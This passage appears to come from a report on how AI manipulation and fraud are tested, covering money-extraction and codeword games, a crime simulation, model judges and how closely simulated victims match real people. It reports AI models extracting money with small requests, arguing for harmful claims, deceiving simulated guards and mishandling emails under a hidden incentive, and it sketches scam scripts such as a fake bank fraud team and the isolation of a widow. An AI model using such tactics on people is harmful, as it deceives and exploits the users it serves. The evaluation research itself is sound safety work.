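No program can look up whether a victim has come to trust a false recruiter, so a person or a model judge has to read the conversation and decide. The judge has the most influence in VirtualCrime (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation that puts the tested model in charge of a small criminal gang in a text-based world of prisons, ships, hospitals and similar places. If the model tries to talk its way past a guard, the judge assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so its estimates largely determine whether the guard falls for the story. The software then draws an outcome at random according to those probabilities, and another model updates the world, including what the guards do next.

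Checking the result with a program avoids this problem but doesn't show why the simulated victim paid. A victim that gives $2 in response to a touching appeal counts the same as one that believes a lie or one that pays because paying seems to fit the story.

### OpenAI's two games and what followed

OpenAI ran MakeMePay 1,000 times for each model it compared in the GPT-4.5 card, with its older model GPT-4o as the simulated victim. GPT-4.5 obtained money in 57% of games, the highest rate. It had developed a strategy of asking for small sums, such as "just $2 or $3". OpenAI's research agent, deep research, got paid less often but took 21% of all the money available, more than any other model. The better measure depends on the crime, since a scammer who can write to a million people might choose GPT-4.5, whereas one with a single rich target would do better with deep research.

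In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o. Deep research won 24%, a lower rate than GPT-4o's when it played the manipulator. OpenAI ran 32 games for each codeword, such as "combat" or "crate".

These results show how much a score depends on the opponent. Grok 4.20's win rate of 8% came against Grok 3 Mini, so the two percentages can't show whether GPT-4.5 is the better manipulator. A developer can compare its own models over time only if it uses the same victim in every test. But over the years, that victim will fall further behind the models that try to manipulate it.

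OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as Medium and cautioned that the scores were probably lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might raise them. It also said it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence operations on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A ten-minute game with a stranger tests neither. OpenAI has also used other persuasion tests, and its *o3-mini System Card* refers to two with people.

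No threshold test of persuasion replaced these games. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the revised Preparedness Framework, assessed the models only against the three categories OpenAI still tracked. Other researchers still use the games. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapted MakeMePay for human players, who also had an imaginary $100 and a limit of ten rounds.

### Capability, propensity or a gullible victim

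A high score can mean that the tested model is skilled, that it readily manipulates, or that the victim model is easy to fool. The table compares what a high score can mean in seven tests. Two of the tests come from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026).

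| Test | Simulated victim | What counts | Scored by | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay | A mark with $100 | A payment, or the total paid | Program, sometimes with a model's help | Capability against one victim model, lowered by refusals |
| MakeMeSay | A chat partner who does not know about the game | The victim says the codeword and cannot identify it afterwards | Program and model judge | Capability against one victim model, lowered by refusals |
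| Kowal and colleagues | A user with an initial belief | An attempt to persuade | Model judge | Propensity, when told to persuade |
| SE-VSim | A professional with a set personality | Information or trust gained | Two people and a model judge | The victim model's weakness |
| VirtualCrime | Guards, police and others in a text world | Progress in a crime, and harm beyond what it requires | Model judges and a program | Capability in that world, and propensity for excessive harm |
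| Zaman and colleagues | Buyers, jurors, rival negotiators and others | False answers, hidden messages and similar acts | Program | Propensity |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A user with set knowledge and resistance | At least one of eight manipulative cues in a reply | Model judge | Propensity |

Kowal and colleagues avoid the problem of gullible victims by scoring whether the tested model tries to persuade the simulated user, regardless of whether it succeeds. The simulated user only keeps the conversation going, and a separate model judges whether the tested model made an attempt. They used 600 topics, from harmless facts to the claim that the user should abduct people for ransom. Every model argued for the harmless claims. GPT-4o refused to argue for between 10% and 40% of the plainly harmful ones, depending on the subject. After the researchers retrained it on harmful examples, it almost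 never refused. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the most ethically fraught cases.

The researchers defend counting attempts by arguing that one that fails in a test may still raise doubts, or may work on a vulnerable person outside the test. That is reasonable for terrorist recruitment, where one success in ten thousand could be a disaster. The test has also been useful. After the researchers told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics over 50 percentage points less often. But the researchers told each model to persuade, so the score measures how readily it follows that instruction, not how often it would manipulate someone unprompted. The test also counts an honest argument for a controversial opinion as an attempt.

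Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions more carefully. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, changing whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much manipulation would help. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and the score is the share of answers that are misleading or false. In another setting, the model sorts a manager's email with a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic will count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried those messages, even with permission. Llama 3.3 70B mishandled them about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when its instructions forbade it to let the topic affect its sorting.

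The most manipulative model in one setting was often not the most manipulative in another. Zaman and colleagues compared each pair of settings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the first five settings. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least as a seller. Six models are too few to measure any one correlation precisely, but the results count against the idea that a single test can reveal a model's general propensity to manipulate.

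The low correlation may also come from a very broad definition of manipulation. In one setting, six villagers decide how much to pay into a shared fund, and the score rises as the tested model pays less. Paying less is selfish, but it need not involve influencing anyone. The score in the debate setting instead depends on how far three model jurors change their beliefs, so it partly tests the jurors.

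The results from SE-VSim are more informative about its simulated victims than about its attackers. Kumarage and colleagues generated 1,350 conversations, 900 of them malicious, to study which personalities give in and to build a system that detects the attacks. They found that agreeable victims were easier to exploit, and so were conscientious ones when the attacker seemed official or professional. They compared these patterns with psychological research to judge whether the simulation was realistic.

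This comparison is a weak check. A language model has probably read that agreeable people are trusting, so it can imitate that trust without behaving like any real agreeable person. The result for conscientiousness is also weak evidence, because either outcome would have matched some published studies. The paper's background section cites studies in which low conscientiousness makes people vulnerable, and its results section cites others in which high conscientiousness does.

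VirtualCrime has 40 tasks, including theft, kidnapping and prison riots. Tang and colleagues gave the models up to 60 turns for each task. For four of the eight models, the typical action had a better than 80% chance of at least partial success, according to the median of several judges. Five human volunteers tried the same tasks, with up to three volunteers per task, and together solved 19. The researchers also used a keyword search of the models' descriptions of their actions to measure "over-harm", meaning force or destruction beyond what the crime needed. This measure doesn't depend on whether the judge decides that the action succeeds.

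The models' behaviour was most sophisticated when they deceived people and coordinated the gang, rather than in technical attacks. This is limited evidence for choosing between cyber and manipulation tests, because deception is easier to demonstrate in a text world. A model can write out a convincing lie in full, but it can only describe hacking a door because there is no real lock or computer to attack. The same models might look much more technical in a cyber range.

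Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity in simulated conversations by checking the model's replies for the eight cues described earlier. At least one cue appeared in 64.5% of replies when the researchers told the model to manipulate, 22.3% when they gave it only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when they just asked it to help the user decide. The first two rates are more than twice the corresponding rates in the conversations with people. The researchers also mention OpenDeception, which uses several models to simulate deceptive conversations.

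### Why the tests rank models differently

Dementaviciute and colleagues reran nine published tests, including both of OpenAI's games, with the same victim model and the same judge wherever a test needed one. Seven different models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight most reliable tests was weak, at 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero. Safety frameworks are mainly meant for those advanced models, so a developer's choice of test could largely determine whether its new model looks more manipulative than a rival's.

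Results were more consistent across the tests of honest persuasion, where more capable models generally did better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of these five tests, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It had refused to play every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero.

Some refusals are hard to spot. In one of the nine tests, the model is asked to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, and the score is how often the victim then gives that answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of supporting it. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived the victim 91% of the time, compared with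 63% for the typical model. The models that declined most often were generally the most effective when they complied.

The 91% may somewhat overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model may have written supporting paragraphs mainly for the claims that were easiest to defend. Even so, the original score gave almost the opposite impression. A low score on a manipulation test may mean that safety training worked, which is reassuring about the released model but much less so about a stolen copy that someone has retrained to comply. Testing a version without safety training would separate willingness from ability, but few outside researchers can do this.

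The choice of victim also mattered, though less. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the victim model in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. In three of the original studies, each tested model also played the victim in its own test, so a more capable persuader may also have faced a more sceptical victim. Using the same victim for every model removes that problem but makes all the results depend on the quirks of one model.

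### How accurate model judges are

Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a harder set. The researchers checked it on 499 replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from early versions of their human studies, with 5,401 labels. On the clear examples, the judge found 93.8% of the replies that contained a given cue, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained that cue.

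On the harder set, people saw no cue in about three in ten of the replies the judge had flagged. The researchers had drawn this set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. Neither 95% nor 57% is a good estimate of the judge's accuracy in ordinary conversation, where most replies are plainly innocent and a judge that never flagged anything would usually be right.

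The human labels for these harder examples are also an unreliable standard. Experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with laypeople, but they agreed little with either. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge may have captured a more stable, though conservative, idea of the cues. With agreement this low, it is equally possible that the definitions are too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

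General audits of model judges are more encouraging, but they mostly cover easier tasks. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges, with five styles of instruction, on 534 labelled items. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several large open models agreed closely with the human labels. But none of the eight categories was manipulation. The nearest had 50 items about instructions for malicious code or phishing. Most items were a single question with its answer, and one person supplied all the labels. The researchers also had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked material that looked harmful, which a manipulation judge would have to read routinely.

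Government institutes from several countries compared two model judges with human annotators on tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Their main measure was the share of tasks on which a judge and a human disagreed about whether the tested agent had passed. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have drawn them towards agreement. An agent failed whether it completed a fraud or carried out only part of it, so a judge could misjudge how far the fraud got and still agree with the human. The exercise therefore tested whether judges can recognise misbehaviour, which is easier than deciding how well a deception worked.

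Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their model judge with people on only one of the nine tests, because it was the only test with a model judge whose human verdicts had been published. The judge agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts about which of two written arguments was more persuasive. In MakeMeSay, they added a second judge, which agreed only moderately well with the first on individual games but ranked the models in almost exactly the same order. Errors of this kind tend to average out when a developer compares how manipulative models are, but they matter more when it checks whether a rate has crossed a fixed threshold.

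### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the rate it reports. Suppose a judge flags 90% of the replies that contain a manipulative cue (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of those that don't (its specificity). Both figures are invented. If the true share of manipulative replies is *p*, the judge will flag this share of all replies:

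observed rate = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (observed rate − 0.05) ÷ 0.85

In the human experiments on public policy, Akbulut and colleagues' judge flagged 8.8% of replies when the model had only a hidden goal, and 30.3% when it was also instructed to manipulate. If the judge had the invented error rates, the true rates would be about 4.5% (0.038 ÷ 0.85) and 29.8% (0.253 ÷ 0.85).

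Correcting for the judge's errors halves the lower rate but hardly changes the higher one, because false alarms come from innocent replies and the model with the lower rate gives more of them. In 1,000 replies from the model with only a hidden goal, about 45 are manipulative, and the judge catches 40 of them. It also flags 48 of the 955 innocent ones, so more than half of its 88 flags are wrong. In 1,000 replies from the model instructed to manipulate, the judge misses about 30 manipulative replies and wrongly flags about 35 innocent ones, so the errors nearly cancel out.

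The correction therefore makes the instructions to manipulate look more powerful. The uncorrected rate is 3.4 times as high with them as without them, and the corrected rate is 6.7 times as high. The correction's effect on the rate without those instructions matters more to a developer, because that rate is closer to what happens in ordinary use.

That lower figure depends heavily on the assumed specificity. The corrected rate would be 8.8%, the same as the observed rate, if specificity were 99%, but only about 1% if it were 92%. In the simulated conversations, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies when the model was simply helping, so its specificity on those replies was probably at least about 98%. It may be lower for a model arguing one side of a political question, since such a model writes more sentences that could be mistaken for fearmongering.

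The formula also assumes that the judge errs at the same rate in both groups. A model told to manipulate may do it more blatantly, which would make its cues easier to catch. To correct the rates properly, an evaluator would need people to label a random sample of replies from each group, including replies the judge did not flag.

### Why agreement does not show that a victim would be deceived

Even a judge that matched human annotators perfectly might be a poor guide to whether a deception would work. Suppose a model poses as a bank's fraud team. It calmly tells a customer that someone is attacking her account, gives her a case number and asks her to move her savings to a "safe" account. She does, and loses the money. If the annotators see only the conversation and don't know that the case is invented, they may label every message as ordinary customer service. A judge that gives the same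 labels will score 100% for agreement, even though the deception worked.

Annotators and the judge can also flag a message that does not work on its target. Both will flag a message that accuses someone of abandoning her family if she does not donate, because it is an obvious appeal to guilt, but the person who receives it may laugh and close the window. Annotators also read at leisure, often knowing that they are looking for manipulation, while a victim may be tired, frightened or in a hurry.

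In SE-VSim, annotators labelled success instead of technique, which seems more relevant. Two people and a model judge rated each attack as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful, and their agreement was high, at 0.796 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they were rating whether a simulated victim had given something away in a conversation that two models wrote. VirtualCrime has the same weakness. Two people rated about 200 important turns, and in over 80% of cases both gave the judge's decisions 4 or 5 out of 5. This suggests that the outcomes were plausible, but it doesn't measure how often real people, such as guards, would have responded the same way.

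To test whether a judge can predict deception, an evaluator would need conversations with real people and a record of what those people did. For example, a developer could have a judge score the emails from a phishing drill, then check whether staff clicked more often on those the judge rated more deceptive. Akbulut and colleagues had both kinds of data for public policy, and the model with far more flagged replies was not reliably better at changing people's minds.

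## How closely simulated victims behave like real people

A test with a simulated victim is useful only if the victim behaves enough like a real person, and how closely it must match one depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### Three standards

A simulation could meet any of three standards:

- **Rate:** the tested model succeeds about as often with simulated victims as with people.
- **Ranking:** the most manipulative model in the simulation is also the most manipulative with people, and so on down the list.
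- **Threshold:** a model that crosses a set level with people also crosses it in the simulation, and a model that stays below it with people stays below it in the simulation.

Suppose models A, B and C persuade 10%, 12% and 22% of volunteers to give up a bonus, and a developer has set its threshold at 20%. The table gives results from four simulations, and all the figures are invented. A simulation meets the rate standard if each of its rates is within 3 percentage points of the human rate for the same model.

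| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Rate | Ranking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 12% | 22% | | | |
| Simulation 1 | 40% | 48% | 88% | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Simulation 2 | 12% | 10% | 23% | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| Simulation 3 | 9% | 11% | 19% | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Simulation 4 | 5% | 2% | 60% | Fails | Fails | Meets |

Simulation 1 would raise an alarm about all three models, although the developer could correct this by dividing every figure by four. Simulation 3's figures are nearly perfect, but it misses the only model that should raise an alarm. A correct ranking is enough to tell a developer whether a new release is more manipulative than the last, but deciding whether to release a model requires a simulation that meets the threshold standard.

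### The same persuasion tasks with people and with models

Google DeepMind has run similar manipulation tests with simulated users and with real people. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested used manipulative cues more often with simulated users. When told to manipulate, it used them in 64.5% of replies to simulated users and 30.3% of replies to people. When given only a hidden goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulation correctly showed that the model used more manipulative cues when told to manipulate, but its rates were 2.1 and 2.5 times as high as those with people. If Google had set an alert level at 20%, the model with only a hidden goal would have crossed it in the simulation but stayed well below it with people.

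The paper's appendix calls the simulated results "broadly similar" to the human ones. They fall in a similar order, but the simulated rates are higher. The main text attributes this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The harsher instructions that the researchers could use in simulation may also explain some of the gap. The comparison covers only what the persuader writes, not how often the victim gives in.

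*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well models simulate the person being persuaded. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, the forum in the Zurich experiment. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

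Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, the published error rates also show how often each model was "persuaded" overall:

| Judged by | Replies that changed a mind | Wrong about individual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real posters | 50% | |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.5% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.6% | 45.6% |

The same arguments can look weak or almost irresistible depending on which model plays the victim. MiniMax-M2.5 matches the human persuasion rate almost exactly, but only because its two kinds of error cancel out, so an evaluator who checked only the overall rate would mistake it for an excellent simulated victim. Some of the disagreement between models and people may arise because forum posters never read some of the replies that earned no delta, but this is unlikely to explain errors of over 40%.

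The models also responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post, while real posters responded better to new ideas and confident language. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Because appeals to guilt and fear are emotional, a manipulation test with simulated victims might underestimate a persuader that relies on them.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could simulate changes of opinion in 391 British volunteers. The volunteers rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and rated the statements again. The models received each person's background, personality scores and first rating,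 and predicted the second. Their average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. GPT-5-Mini predicted the overall average to within about 0.01 points, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82.

People mostly kept their opinions, and when they changed them, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The models made small changes more often than people did. A simulated victim that behaves this way would probably be too easy to manipulate if any change of opinion counts as success, and too hard if success means a drastic step such as emptying a bank account.

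The predictions were much worse when the models had to make up the first rating themselves. Adding demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy. Many simulated victims are based only on such details, and the simulated target in MakeMePay is based on even less information.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that these errors do not affect every persuader equally, so they matter even to a developer that only wants to rank models. The researchers tested five leading models and a script that just repeated, at every turn, that the claim was true (or false). Against two simulated targets made from ordinary language models, the script ranked first against one and second against the other. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments hardly moved the target,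 while the script moved its belief by 89 points out of 100.

The script came last against a third target, which kept a separate record of several related beliefs and updated them by fixed rules of probability. The study's human volunteers talked only to GPT-5, so nobody knows how the six would rank with real people, but it is hard to believe that repeating one sentence would beat most of the leading models. The third target isn't clearly realistic either. A model judge rated it as human-like as real participants, but the target predicted individual people's beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary targets did.

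The evidence is thinnest for fraud. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), which simulates phishing attacks, notes that most research on model-written phishing messages still relies on people to judge whether the messages work. Only a few researchers have tried simulated victims, for instance by giving GPT-4 a set of personality traits and asking how it would react to an email.

### Surveys, tutoring and customer service

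Researchers have compared people with simulated people much more often outside persuasion. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to economic choices. Each model had to predict how a group of people had divided their answers to a multiple-choice question. In simplified form, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of an even guess)

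An even guess gives every answer the same share. If 80% of people said yes to a yes-or-no question, an even guess of 50% is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18 points, which is 40% less than the even guess, so it scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Ten models scored below zero, meaning an even guess would have been closer.

Larger models did better, with each doubling in size raising the score by roughly the same amount. Giving models more time to reason did not help. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide people. Tuned models tend to concentrate on the most likely answer, so they lose some of the variety in human opinion.

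Newer models may score higher than these did, but even a high score would be little evidence that a model can simulate fraud victims. Suppose 1 person in 200 falls for a scam. A model that predicts no victims is off by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 49.5 for an even guess, so it scores 99 by the formula above despite missing every victim. The benchmark also uses single questions, so it includes no attempts at persuasion.

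Attempts to reproduce whole experiments with models offer a closer comparison. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe two large attempts in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. Simulated effects correlated with human ones at roughly 0.85 in one collection and 0.5 in the other, but were larger than the human effects. In one attempt, covering 156 experiments, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation with that many false positives could easily make a harmless persuader look dangerous.

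The most encouraging results come from *SimulatorArena*, in which Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. The people wanted help with a maths problem or a piece of writing, then rated the assistant. Ratings from simulated users with ordinary instructions correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. When each simulated user also had a detailed profile of a real person's knowledge and style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

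These correlations are high enough to be useful for ranking, but the researchers extracted the profiles from real people's conversations, which had to be collected first. They also calculated the correlations across combinations of assistant and task type, such as one assistant on the hardest maths problems. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because people and simulated users both struggle with hard problems, rather than because they prefer the same assistants.

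Later work on similar tasks has had mixed results. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators agree more closely with the same human ratings than prompted ones do. *KnowSim* (2026) found correlations of only 0.08 to 0.49 on question-answering tasks, depending on the task and the quality measured.

In customer service, simulated users tend to make the tested system look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 tasks. The service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and volunteered more information at the start. If a simulated victim volunteered bank details in the same way, the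 tested model would look more skilled at manipulation than it is.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers could be higher or lower than with real people. They grouped retail tasks by how often the agent completed them with a simulated customer, then repeated the tasks with people as the customers. Across the difficulty levels, success rates with American participants differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points. Tasks that the agent had completed 60% of the time in simulation succeeded 39% of the time with people, and tasks that it had never completed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time.

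The last figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers ran each task only five times in simulation, and five failures do not show that a task is impossible. Even so, a simulated success rate of zero in a threshold test does not mean that a model would fail with people.

### Likely reasons for the mismatch

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, which makes them cooperative when they play victims. Other models may be too suspicious, perhaps because developers have trained them to recognise scams. Evaluators can't easily correct either tendency with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to avoid the unrealistic habits they had found, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably more realistic at simulating customers either, although they did better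 on Hu and colleagues' survey questions.

Simulating victims with too little variety causes a different error. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 950 each have a 1% chance of falling for a scam and the other 50, who are lonely or confused, each have a 20% chance. The scam will catch about 20 people, about half of them from the vulnerable 50. A simulation in which everyone has a 2% chance would give the same total but hide the group in most danger. It would also miss the harm from a model that learned to pick out those 50. Simulations may be least accurate for the people evaluators think about least. Seshadri and colleagues found an average error of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

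A simulated victim also has nothing to lose, so it may part with money more easily than a person would. In a romance scam, it could instead be harder to fool, because it isn't lonely and has no reason to want the stranger to be real. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that even their more structured target leaves out trust between people and threats to a person's identity.

The victim model may recognise the test. Newer models' training data may include descriptions of MakeMePay and what the mark is supposed to do. Hullman and colleagues raise the same worry about simulated experiments, where a model may repeat a published result from its training data instead of predicting how people would behave. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing new scenarios, but a stranger who asks for money within ten messages will still look like a test.

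The attacker and the simulated victim are usually trained on much of the same text, and sometimes they are the same model. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another about which arguments were persuasive considerably more than any of them agreed with people. An attacker may therefore write arguments that work better on a simulated victim than on a person. Using several victim models from different developers would help less than one might expect, because they could all share the same mistake.

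### Where simulation is still useful

Despite these faults, simulation is a sensible way to decide what to test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". A developer might have 200 combinations of scenario, persona and instructions, but only enough money to test five on volunteers. It could simulate all 200 and choose five, mostly those that look most dangerous but also some that look safe, in case the simulation is wrong about them. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary human study.

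Simulation also suits regression tests, which check whether a new version of a model has become worse than the last one. If the simulated victim and the scenarios stay the same, many of the victim's faults will affect both versions equally. A jump in the success rate from 20% to 40% is therefore worth investigating, even if neither figure matches what people would do. The new version might only be exploiting a weakness in the victim, like the script that won by repeating itself, but reading a sample of the conversations would often reveal this.

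Simulation may be the only way to test scenarios that ethics committees would not approve, such as a fake romance with a widow. If the tested model tries to isolate a simulated widow from her family and asks for her savings, the developer has learned that the model will attempt this kind of manipulation, which is important whether or not a real widow would have paid. The test can't establish how often the model would do this with real people, and it is even weaker evidence of how many people would be harmed.

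### A calibration design

A developer could find out which of the three standards its simulation meets by running one scenario on people as well. Zhou and colleagues recommend something similar for customer service, with simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For manipulation, the design might look like this:

1. Choose one scenario and one outcome, such as whether a volunteer gives up a real bonus that is hers to keep.
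2. Choose six persuaders that should differ widely: four models of varying ability, a model that only makes small talk, and a script that repeats its request.
3. Recruit 1,200 volunteers and assign 200 to each persuader. Before the conversation, ask each volunteer how she plans to use the bonus, how much she needs it and how far she trusts strangers.
4. Give a simulated copy of each volunteer the same answers, and run it against the same persuader with the same instructions, turn limit and scoring.
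5. Adjust the simulation using the results for five persuaders, then predict the human success rate of the sixth. Repeat this until the simulation has predicted all six.

With 200 people, a success rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the developer shouldn't demand more precision than that from the simulation. Before seeing any results, it could set these pass marks:

- **Rate:** each prediction is within 5 points of the human rate.
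- **Ranking:** the simulation gets the order right for every pair of persuaders whose human rates differ by at least 10 points, and doesn't place the script or the small talk above a model that did clearly better with people.
- **Threshold:** every persuader that exceeds the developer's alert level with people also exceeds it in the simulation.

The threshold mark means little unless at least one persuader exceeds the alert level with real people and at least one stays below it. If none exceeds it, the developer could add a model without safety training or set a lower alert level for practice.

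A simulation that passes only on ranking would be good enough for regression tests. If it passes on all three, the developer could reasonably use it to clear a new model whose predicted rate is at least 10 points below the alert level. The developer would still test any model closer to that level on people, because the errors in the human sample and the simulation could together hide a dangerous result. Six persuaders are too few to prove that the simulation never misses a dangerous one, so the developer has good reason to add every later human study to the comparison.

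The developer could also use the paired results to make its human estimates more precise. Hullman and colleagues prefer this approach, statistical calibration, to simply assuming that a simulation which worked once will work again. Suppose 15% of the 200 people who talked to one model gave up the bonus, compared with 30% of their simulated copies. The developer then simulates 10,000 other people from the same population, whose starting answers it has collected, and 32% of those copies give up the bonus. The corrected estimate is:

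corrected rate = human rate + *w* × (simulated rate for the others − simulated rate for the tested people)

The weight *w* depends on how well each copy predicts the behavior of the person it simulates. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 15% + (32% − 30%) = 17%. The simulated people give in twice as often as the real ones, but this bias mostly cancels out in the subtraction because it affects both simulated rates.

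How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between what people do and what their copies do. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, *n* people give as much precision as *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) people would alone. If *r* is 0.8, the 200 volunteers give as much precision as about 556 people. If *r* is 0.2, they give as much as 208, so 10,000 simulated conversations add the equivalent of only eight people. Developers may currently get results closer to the lower figure, since the best agreement score Chen and colleagues found was 0.178, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

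*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with "digital twins", which are simulated copies of real people based on extensive information about them. The twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needed. A developer should therefore calculate *r* from its own pilot before it cuts the human sample.

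A pass would apply only to similar scenarios, people and models. Zaman and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' manipulation rankings in different settings, so a simulation that works for small bonuses may fail for phishing emails. The developer would need a new human sample for phishing, which it could collect by sending the same emails in a workplace phishing drill.
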